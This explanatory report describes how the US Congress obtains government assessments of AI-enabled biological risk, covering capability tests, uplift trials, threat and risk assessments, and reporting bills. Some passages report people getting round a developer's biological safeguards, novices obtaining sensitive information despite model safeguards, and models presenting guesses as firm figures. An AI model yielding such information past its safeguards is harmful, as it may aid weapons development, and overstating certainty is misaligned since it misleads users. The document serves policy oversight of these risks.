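# How Legislatures Obtain Government Assessments of AI-Enabled Biological Risk

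## Why legislators depend on the executive for this knowledge

A government assessment of AI-enabled biological risk is an official judgement of how much AI could help someone make or use a biological weapon, and how well existing defences would work. Legislatures request these assessments because they have to decide whether to regulate AI models, fund defences or do nothing, and they have very little of the relevant knowledge themselves. The companies that build AI models know how those models perform, while executive agencies know about hostile states, dangerous pathogens and the condition of the public health system. Legislatures have to get this knowledge from both, usually through the executive.

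No US federal law establishes broad regulatory authority over AI or its use in biology, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a short paper by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office. The only overarching biological safety scheme with enforceable penalties, the Federal Select Agent Program, covers only certain agents and toxins. So no agency is responsible for the whole subject, and each knows what it has learned from its own narrower work.

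### Two kinds of model

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which developers train largely on text from the internet. Users ask questions in ordinary language, and the same system that drafts a letter can also summarise virology papers or suggest why an experiment failed. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

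The worry about chatbots is that, by explaining and troubleshooting on request, they might supply some of the scarce expertise that biological weapons have always required. Specialists use the term uplift for the difference between what a person can do with an AI model and what the same person can do without it. The usual historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to use biological agents in the 1990s. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the cult got through many of the necessary steps with fewer than two dozen technical members. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that current AI systems could plausibly have filled the gaps in knowledge that stopped the cult. Nobody can test that claim, but it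 explains why attention has settled on groups with some scientific training but no deep expertise. A complete novice may still lack too much laboratory skill to succeed, and a state programme can hire experts.

Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design molecules. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts molecular structures. Evo 2, trained on 9 trillion nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), can be used for prediction and design across DNA, RNA and proteins. These models are most useful to people who already have a laboratory and know how to work in it, so the concern is that they could increase the worst harm a capable team, perhaps a government one, could cause. Such a team might design an agent that does not exist in nature, or one that companies selling made-to-order DNA would fail to recognise when they screen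 an order. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that someone must still build and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it works, and many designs may not.

The difference in ownership between chatbots and biological models matters to a legislature about as much as the difference in function. A few companies run the leading chatbots on their own computers, so they can test and restrict them and watch for abuse. Many biological models come from academic groups that publish the code and the trained model for anyone to download. When Google DeepMind tried to restrict AlphaFold 3, scientists protested in an open letter, and within six months the company had released the code and the model. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3 per cent of biological models have any safeguards. A committee can at least write to a company to ask how people are using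 its frontier chatbot, but there is often nobody who could answer that question about a model that thousands of people may have copied.

Chatbots and biological design tools are also becoming harder to tell apart. Developers now sell AI agents that read the literature and propose experiments, and some laboratories run experiments with very little human involvement. An assessment that covers only chatbots or only design tools could miss what a user can do with both.

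### Who knows what

Developers hold the results of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and several publish summaries when they release a model. In June 2026 Anthropic judged the remaining risk that its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models would contribute to novel weapons to be low but higher than for any earlier model, and it called the underlying judgement much less clear than before. A legislator can read that assessment, but checking it requires access to the model and biologists who can grade its answers. Developers also see things that tests would not show. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had got round its biological safeguards. It described them as working scientists and did not allege that they meant harm. A government agency would have had trouble detecting this activity from outside the company.

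The government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier AI models. CSIS urged Congress to fund CAISI properly and wanted it to lead the testing of biological models too, with help from TRAINS, an interagency taskforce that tests AI for national security risks. The national laboratories have secure facilities and working scientists, and Lawrence Livermore has already run a small laboratory study of uplift. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also responsible for writing the standards and tests for companies that screen DNA orders.

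Intelligence agencies hold the government's knowledge of hostile actors. In their threat assessments, they judge who wants to cause harm and what those actors are able to do. The public versions can be very general. In November 2023, *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken, 2023) relayed to Congress the intelligence community's warning that year that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms for them. That warning is too general to draft a statute from. Agencies typically classify the details that might help, such as which group is recruiting microbiologists.

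The health and homeland security departments are responsible for the defences. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Agriculture Department keep the list of regulated agents and toxins, which has 63 entries by CSIS's count. The Department of Homeland Security warned in 2024 that AI could help malicious actors plan and carry out biological attacks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a dedicated biosecurity team in the health department to coordinate the rest of government, a recommendation that makes sense only if coordination is currently poor. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy writes research rules that apply across agencies.

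A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and it requires information from nearly all of these holders. A test score alone doesn't show whether a hostile group would use the model or whether hospitals would detect the outbreak in time. An intelligence analyst who knows the group may never have seen the score. Congress can therefore question each agency separately and still not learn the overall risk.

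### Patrols and alarms

Legislatures normally depend on the executive for information. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes oversight as largely dependent on what agencies supply, most of it in thousands of written reports. By one count, the 2017–18 Congress alone enacted 3,359 reporting requirements. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a legislature in that position controls anything.

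The best-known answer is optimistic. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) divides oversight into police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, as in yearly budget hearings, to catch and discourage violations. A fire alarm is a set of rules and procedures that lets citizens and interest groups inspect agency decisions and complain about them to the agency, the courts or Congress. The paper argues that legislators who want to be re-elected will prefer fire alarms, because these direct their attention to the violations that voters and organised interests care about. On this view, Congress can conduct fewer patrols without neglecting oversight.

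Alarms can work well. In 2014 journalists and an inspector general reported on long waiting lists at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans who were on them, and Congress investigated and then legislated. In that case the patients knew they were waiting, and the harm had already happened. With AI and biology, the harm that matters most has not happened yet, and the people placed to see it coming mostly work for AI companies or hold security clearances. Outside testers can examine an unreleased model only if the developer shares it. Federal law has protected civil servants' right to give information to Congress since 1912, which gives Congress some help in learning what agencies know, but that protection does not extend to the staff of private laboratories.

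Congress does receive some warnings. Earlier in 2026, a group of life scientists, biotechnology developers and AI companies asked Congress in a letter to make DNA order screening mandatory. Anthropic's September report was also a warning of sorts, from the company whose safeguards had failed. These warnings are useful, but they reach Congress when the people holding the information decide to send them. A legislature that waits for others to raise concerns about biological risk might see no unmistakable sign of it until an outbreak occurs.

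That pushes Congress back towards patrols, which need expertise. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) observes that members of Congress have less expertise than the executive and poorer access to policy information. Kenneth Lowande's scheme, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, sorts the contents of oversight reports into findings about past events, evaluations of them, predictions and recommendations. Congress's disadvantage is worse on AI and biological weapons because legislators mostly want a prediction, not the kind of findings an auditor gets by sampling last year's payments, and there are no past cases to check it against.

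Ban and Hill also offer some of the only hard evidence on how much oversight achieves. They studied improper payments by federal agencies, a problem that both parties want solved and auditors can measure in dollars, and tracked what happened after Congress called an agency to a hearing. Payment errors fell in later years, but only by roughly a tenth of what the White House budget office counts as a good annual improvement. Across government, the average error rate rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021. The study does not show that asking agencies for information is futile, because it measures whether they changed their behaviour, which is harder to achieve than getting them to answer a question. Reported errors rose in the year of the hearing, apparently because officials had started looking properly, so attention from Congress seems to have improved the information before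 it reduced the errors.

Scholars also disagree about whether Congress can believe what officials tell it. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one camp that assumes expert officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to abandoning it, and another that assumes oversight solves the problem. Neither assumption is safe for AI-enabled biological risk. An agency asked to assess it may also be defending its budget or a White House policy it is part of. Legislators would ordinarily protect themselves by consulting a second source that could contradict the agency, but there are few such sources on this subject.

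### The tools, and the option of deferring

Congress has six main ways to get an assessment. A reporting requirement obliges an agency to send Congress a written report on a stated question by a stated date. Agency staff write the report and may put the sensitive part in a classified annex, which only cleared readers can open. In a briefing, officials or experts speak to legislators or their staff, usually in private. Briefings are quick to arrange but leave little for anyone else to check. A standing testing programme gives a government body the continuing job of evaluating new models. It produces fresh evidence as the technology changes, while a single report describes one moment. An independent study is done by someone outside the responsible agency, such as the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), an expert commission or a contractor. It gives Congress a second opinion,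 but whoever conducts it still needs data from the agencies and companies concerned. At a hearing, a committee questions witnesses, normally in public and often under oath. A hearing can bring out what the witnesses already know, but it involves no new testing. Compulsory process is chiefly the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Committees generally use it after voluntary requests have failed.

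| Tool | Who does the work | Who may read the result | Can Congress compel an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirement | The agency named in the law | Often the public; cleared readers for a classified annex | Yes, the agency has a legal duty to report |
| Briefing | Officials or outside experts | The people in the room | No |
| Standing testing programme | Government testers | The agency first, then whoever the law or the agency allows | A law can bind the agency; no agency has broad authority over developers |
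| Independent study | Auditors, a commission or contractors | Usually the public | Depends on the authors' own rights of access |
| Hearing | Committee members and staff | The public, unless the committee closes the session | Witnesses usually come voluntarily; a subpoena can require them to |
| Subpoena | Committee members and staff | The committee, which decides on release | Yes in law; enforcement against executive officials is weak |

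Legislatures get much of this information through channels less formal than any listed in the table. The Congressional Research Service describes staff contacts and voluntary answers to requests as the unseen but predominant part of congressional investigations.

Congress could also commission nothing and continue to defer to the executive on AI and biosecurity while overseeing what it does. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an alternative to new legislation. The option is defensible because the executive has the expertise and has been active, with a July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research and a November 2026 policy on screening DNA orders. Legislation based on little evidence can also do harm, and Kuiken warned in 2023 that broad rules on AI might unintentionally hamper other kinds of research.

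Congress could supervise those two policies closely and still learn very little about what the next AI model can do. The July policy still permits purely computational research, including the development of models that could design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, takes part. The November policy imposes duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA and on their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers.

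## What a government assessment can measure

A request to assess the biological risk of AI can mean four things. An agency could test what a model can do (a capability evaluation), measure how much it helps a person (an uplift study), judge who would use it to cause harm (a threat assessment), or estimate how likely that harm is and how bad it would be (a risk assessment). A model can look alarming in one of these assessments and fairly harmless in another, but bills often merge them, which lets an agency reply with whichever is easiest to produce.

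### What a model can do

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and compare its score with that of human experts. A widely used biological example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in virology, some with images, on which experts average 22.1 per cent. *Five Lessons from Having Helped Run an AI-Biology RCT*, by the independent AI evaluator METR (2026), reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the virologists who took the test, even on questions from their own specialties. In its April 2026 system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic reported a score of 57.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. By September, Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58 per cent on a slightly updated version, according to Anthropic's card for that model.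 It is hard to tell from these scores whether the models had stopped improving at virology or the test could no longer measure their improvement.

Other tests cover design. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gives models a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, then asks them to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. Since 2018 the company has set the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card, Claude Mythos 5 beat the 90th-percentile human score on prediction, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of the people had. The sequences are unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In another Dyno test, on a harmless virus used in gene therapy, Mythos 5 made better predictions than an off-the-shelf specialised protein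 model. This result is one reason to doubt that an assessment can treat chatbots and biological AI models separately.

Testers need access to the model, preferably a version without safeguards, because a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. They also need questions that have not leaked and experts to take the same test. None of this is very expensive; METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create. Testers can rerun it on every new model, which greatly helps a government office trying to keep up with releases.

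The scores can mislead. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below its predecessor's 0.81, largely because it wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not believe the model had become less capable. The company also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past order screening, because the automatic grading may pass designs that would not work and fail some that might.

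A more basic limit is that a capability score measures how a model performs alone or with a tester who knows how to prompt it. When models did worse than experts, a low score was decent evidence that they could not help anyone much. Now that models do better than experts, a high score does not show whether an untrained person could use the answers.

### How much a model helps a person

To measure uplift, researchers must randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. They need enough participants, a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, and graders who do not know which participants had AI.

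A study by the American research organisation RAND shaped the early debate. In its 2024 red-team exercise, small teams posing as attackers planned biological attacks, some using a language model and the internet and others using the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were. The result is now mostly of historical interest because the models dated from 2023.

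*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with mid-2025 models. The study gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one task each, either with AI or with the internet alone.

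The main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, not a ratio of two percentages. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. Yet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study's weaknesses are that participants knew which condition they were in, some had previously worked on testing language models, and a few found some of the questions online.

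*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the small study, which is sometimes credited to Lawrence Livermore. Ten Los Alamos employees with no bench experience attempted a routine three-day task with bacteria, five using ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five using the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. The paper gives totals of four and three after a second attempt, but its own account of the control group adds up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few to settle whether ChatGPT helps, but the pilot showed that such a study is possible and revealed some odd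 failures. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

The largest public trial came from Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters off. All the participants attempted, without instructions or human help, five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

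Only nine people completed the three core tasks: four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it, and do not prove that AI gave no help.

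The partial results suggest that AI may have given a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

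Participants' accounts help explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and people with AI came to think less of its help as the weeks went on. Participants struggled partly because they lacked manual skill and partly because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Newer models may make fewer of those mistakes, but people would still need time to practice using a pipette.

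In METR's essay, one of the trial's organisers writes that the outcome surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and that several lowered their estimates of the current risk. The organiser also acknowledges that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. A legislature that waits for such evidence will always be reading about old models, so the organiser proposes a trial every six months to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still a reasonable guide.

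#### Trials with trained biologists

Trained teams are harder to recruit than novices, and their success is harder to define when the task is to create something new. Most public evidence on trained teams comes from small exercises that developers run on their own models.

In one study, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the attempt. The twelve people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

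The June exercise looked more worrying. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours with Mythos 5 planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist outscored all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic reported that graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every pair had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift directly. It compared generalists with specialists, with only three pairs of each. When Anthropic repeated it for Mythos 5.1 with five pairs, the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

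### Who would use it

To produce a threat assessment, analysts need secret intelligence and, increasingly, developers' records of suspicious use. However good these sources are, analysts cannot detect someone who tells nobody their plans and has not yet bought anything. They also cannot determine how much an AI model would add to a group's abilities without the results of an uplift study.

Anthropic included part of a threat assessment in the June card. The company thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the model's files. It did not think that such states were currently making this a priority. Anthropic knows a good deal about its own security, but an intelligence agency is much better placed to judge foreign governments' priorities.

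The choice of adversary also determines which uplift study matters. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend describing the adversary first, then choosing the task and equipment to fit. The Active Site trial is directly relevant if legislators are worried about a lone amateur, but almost useless if they are worried about a state laboratory. The partly trained groups that most concern specialists have more training than the undergraduates in that trial and less than the biologists with doctorates in the company exercises.

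### How likely and how severe the harm is

A risk assessment has to combine the other three with a judgement of the defences. In its simplest form, the expected yearly harm is the number of serious attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the damage a success would do. AI could raise any of these. Better screening of DNA orders would lower the chance of success, and faster detection of an outbreak would lower the damage.

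A hypothetical example shows why uplift is only one part of risk. Suppose that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and that AI multiplies this chance by 1.42, the Active Site estimate. The group's chance is still small, at 1.42 in 1,000. But if AI also makes three times as many groups confident enough to try, the expected number of successes more than quadruples. A laboratory trial would miss most of this increase, which comes from the additional attempts. The Active Site participants were also given an equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, which a real attacker would have to arrange.

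Because nobody has good figures for this calculation, an honest assessment gives either a range or a word such as "low", with the reasoning included so that legislators can examine it.

#### Anthropic's changing judgement

Some developers publish reasoning of this kind when they classify their own models. A model crosses the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether its recent models cross this threshold, and applies the safeguards as though they do.

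The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and its definition has changed. Under the April 2026 definition, a model crossed it if it significantly helped attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold because its open-ended reasoning and strategic judgement were weak. Anthropic conceded that many models already gave such teams "significant help" on a very literal reading of the phrase, and it expected to revise the wording.

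By June the threshold had changed. A model now had to be able to substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to a novel weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold too, though with much less confidence than in April. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. It therefore added restrictions on advanced biology for ordinary users.

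The April and June judgements therefore cannot be compared directly. The new wording requires a more specific kind of help from the model but no longer requires damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the changes to company policy. A legislator who read only "not crossed" in both cards would have missed the change in the test and the company's growing concern.

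Anthropic reached the same conclusion in later cards. It put Claude Opus 5 in the lower category only. In September, it found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 and again decided that the model did not cross CB-2. Biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. Anthropic kept its conclusion in the November card for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's finding that no plan in the latest team exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

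Outsiders have had trouble checking these decisions. Thezvi agreed with the November verdict but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed it. The complaint is mostly fair. In April the company named one warning sign, a top mark from at least a third of its experts, but this was one of many signals and the final decision was a matter of judgement. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the September decision, noted that it depended on tests that people have to run by hand. Such tests are slow to repeat, and a government would need its own panel of experts to confirm the result.

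Safeguards complicate classification further. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A capability evaluation of the underlying model would give both the same score, but a risk assessment should treat them differently.

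### How large the risk is

Sceptics stress that building and testing a design takes skills people mostly learn through hands-on practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe skill, more often than knowledge, as the main barrier for an untrained person. The Active Site results support the sceptics. Participants had eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts, but more than nine in ten failed to complete the core tasks, whether or not they had AI.

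Developers' own tests also provide some evidence for the sceptics' view. In June, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to draw up catastrophic scenarios, and graders found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not build and test the model's designs before release, so it does not know whether they would work. In September, the models were still presenting guesses as firm figures, and Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. This suggests that the people who most need the model's help are also the least able to notice its mistakes.

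People who think the risk is larger have a reply to each point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a growing number of people could acquire enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. METR suggests that laboratory trials may also underestimate what AI can do because participants are still learning to use it. About 40 per cent of the Active Site participants who had AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. A trained team already has the manual skills that the undergraduates lacked, so better planning might help it a great deal.

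Much of the disagreement is about how much AI help with planning improves success in the laboratory. For novices, the published evidence favours the sceptics, but it concerns models from the summer of 2025 and is of little use for judging the much stronger ones now on sale. For trained teams, both sides rely mainly on written plans and expert ratings. METR wants researchers to start piloting laboratory trials with experts now. Until those researchers report results, the evidence doesn't support confident claims in either direction.

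### One model, four answers

Suppose that in June 2026 a congressional committee had asked whether Claude Mythos 5 posed a serious biological danger. Officials could have given any of these replies in good faith.

| Question they chose to answer | Reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | It beats human experts on some hard tests | 56 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert average of 22.1 |
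| How much does it help a person? | It helps trained generalists to plan like specialists; its effect in the laboratory is unknown | The crop disease exercise, with six pairs and no group without AI |
| Who would use it? | A determined state might get hold of an unprotected copy, but there is no judgement that any is making this a priority | Anthropic's own view, which intelligence agencies might not share |
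| How likely and how severe is the harm? | The risk is low, but higher than for any earlier Anthropic model | A company judgement, with significant uncertainty |

A committee might rush to restrict the model if it received only the test score, or do nothing if it received only the word "low". Which question it should ask depends on the decision it has to make. Members considering a bill to require safeguards on chatbots would mainly want to know about uplift, and for which users. Members deciding whether to pay for more vaccines or outbreak detection would need the threat and risk assessments and would have little use for the virology score.

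## Reports that a law requires from an agency

A committee can write a specific question into a law, and the responsible agency must then answer it, even if it would rather not. But the agency only has to answer the question as written, so careless wording can produce a useless report that still complies with the law.

### The parts of a requirement

The *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), or H.R. 1736, is a good example of a reporting requirement because it has all the usual parts. The bill passed the House of Representatives in November 2025.

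The Secretary of Homeland Security is the responsible official. Naming one official matters because many departments know a little about this subject, and if they all shared the duty, none would be accountable for it. The Secretary would give Congress an assessment of the terrorism threats that the use of generative AI poses to the United States. It would not include tests of models or an estimate of how much harm an attack would do.

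The required elements narrow the question further. Each assessment must analyse incidents from the previous calendar year in which a foreign terrorist organisation or an individual used, or tried to use, generative AI either to spread extremist messages and recruit people to violence or to get better at developing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The secretary must also recommend countermeasures. The department could add more, but the law does not require it to.

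The secretary must consult the Director of National Intelligence, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies must share what they know. The consultation clause does not mention CAISI or the health department. The bill does not require AI developers to hand over their records of misuse, which may be the best evidence available.

The first assessment is due one year after the bill becomes law, and another is due each year for the next five years. The requirement ends automatically after the sixth report. Six committees receive the reports, including the homeland security and intelligence committees of both houses, but not the Senate health committee, which handles bills on public health emergencies.

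The assessment must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The department must post the unclassified part on its website, and that part cannot include anything marked "For Official Use Only". The bill therefore has no obvious place for sensitive but unclassified information, which includes a good deal of biological information.

### Statute and report language

Congress can also instruct agencies without passing a law. When a committee sends a bill to the floor, it usually publishes a report explaining the bill, which can include instructions to agencies, known as directive report language. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a long section of these instructions. In it, the committee directs the Director of National Intelligence to report within 180 days on foreign cyber criminals, covering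 nine listed topics. It also gives the National Counterterrorism Center 120 days to write a classified report on the obstacles to removing terrorist recruitment material from social media.

These passages have the same parts as a statutory requirement and are easily mistaken for one, but they lack its legal force. A statute must pass both houses and go to the president, and once enacted it binds the agency until Congress changes it. Report language comes from one committee, so an agency that ignores it breaks no law. Most agencies still have a practical reason to comply, because they will need the same committee's goodwill the following year. The committee can make part of its work binding by having the bill adopt it by reference. It did that with the spending schedule in its classified annex, but not with its directions on reports.

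Sometimes the committee puts an instruction in both the bill and its report. Section 615 of the bill would give the director 45 days to write a policy stopping people with security clearances from using what they know to bet on prediction markets, and the committee's report contains nearly the same instruction. The report also repeats the substance of the bill's sections on declassification and cyber criminals. The committee does not explain the repetition, but it probably wants the instructions to remain in the report if a section is dropped from the bill during negotiations.

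Report language would suit a committee that wants a single quick study of AI and biology for its own use, but a yearly assessment meant for several committees and the public needs a statute.

### Five bills compared

Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced at least five bills that would require an official assessment or strategy bearing on AI and biological weapons. The table shows how the bills differ in defining that task.

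| Bill | Who is responsible | Subject | First due | Repeats | Duty to publish | Furthest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2399 (2023) | Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response | Whether AI can be used to develop pathogens or biological or chemical weapons | No date | No schedule | No | Sent to committee, July 2023 |
| S. 501 (2025) | Secretary of Health and Human Services | A strategy for public health preparedness against misuse of AI | 180 days | No | No | Sent to committee, February 2025 |
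| H.R. 1736 (2025) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Terrorist use of generative AI | 1 year | Yearly for 5 more years | Yes | Passed the House, November 2025 |
| H.R. 7058 (2026) | Secretary of State | Malicious use of generative AI by foreign adversaries | 180 days | Yearly for 3 more years | Yes | Approved in committee, March 2026 |
| S. 4363 (2026) | The departments behind the biodefense threat assessment | Risks of engineering biology, and readiness for them | With the next two-yearly update | No | No | Sent to committee, April 2026 |

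#### A duty with no report

The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (S. 2399; H.R. 4704 in the House) came closest to addressing the question most legislators have in mind. It would have required a senior health official to assess whether advances in AI, including chatbots and open-source models, could help someone develop new pathogens or weapons, intentionally or not.

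However, the bill set no deadline and did not require the official to send the assessment to anyone. It provided only that the official's work "may include" putting a summary in the National Health Security Strategy, a government plan for public health emergencies. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, mistakenly describes that summary as required. Congress could therefore have passed S. 2399 and received nothing. The bill did not pass, and the bill tracker Congress Docket lists no action after the day it was introduced.

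#### A strategy instead of an assessment

The *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025), or S. 501, sets much tighter requirements. The health secretary would have 180 days to set out the department's duties and goals, define measures of success, identify gaps in public health capabilities, and explain how to fill them. The strategy would have to address, at a minimum, biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment.

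This would help a committee decide how much to spend on vaccines or hospitals. But the bill takes the threat as given, so the department could write the whole strategy without testing a model or judging how likely an attack is. The department must consult, among others, companies developing medical countermeasures, which know the subject well but also stand to gain from a strategy that finds large gaps. Senators Budd and Markey introduced an earlier version in 2023. S. 501 has not moved beyond the Senate health committee either.

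#### Counting last year's incidents

H.R. 1736 got the furthest. A House committee approved it 21–0, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket, and the House then passed it by voice vote. The bill went to the Senate homeland security committee the next day, and LegiScan, another tracker, lists no action since then.

The bill's weakness is that it requires analysis only of incidents in the previous year. Yet its sponsor, Representative Pfluger, told the House that the country's response "cannot be reactive" and had to anticipate terrorists' future methods (Congressional Record, 2025). Reviewing past incidents works tolerably for propaganda, which terrorist groups produce constantly and in public. For biological weapons, the department might have no known incidents to report in most years, and Congress would then learn nothing from the analysis about what the newest models could do. None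 of the three members who spoke in the debate mentioned biological weapons. They talked mainly about propaganda and recruitment, and the department might reasonably focus its analysis on those topics too.

The *Foreign Adversary AI Risk Assessment and Diplomacy Act* (2026), or H.R. 7058, has a similar incident clause but applies it to hostile states, namely China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also requires the State Department to analyze emerging trends. Its secrecy rule is stricter than the one in H.R. 1736. The classified annex may be used only to protect intelligence sources and methods, so an official could not move a finding there simply because it was embarrassing.

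Choosing the State Department makes more sense for diplomacy than for biology. The reports would go only to the two foreign affairs committees, so the members who write health and technology law would not receive them directly. The House committee approved the bill 45–0. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Representative Baumgartner, offered the text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence law. Reporting requirements are often added to the NDAA because it is one of the few bills that Congress treats as having to pass every year.

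#### Biology without the word AI

The *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), or S. 4363, would add an analysis of engineering biology, the deliberate redesign of living systems, to the biodefense threat assessment that several departments already update every two years. The analysis would cover risks including accidents and the misuse of "methods, tools, or information". The bill never mentions AI, though biological AI models would plainly count as tools. A chatbot that troubleshoots an experiment probably would too, but officials could leave chatbots out and still comply.

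In other respects it is the best drafted of the five. The departments must assess "current and anticipated" risks, so a report on past incidents alone would not be enough. They must also look for gaps and overlaps in existing rules. Their recommendations must include detailed legislative proposals and a funding estimate, which would give a committee something to vote on. The departments must consult life scientists who have had no federal grant or contract for five years, presumably to hear from people who don't depend on the agencies for their income. The Congressional Research Service still listed the bill as an option for Congress in November 2026.

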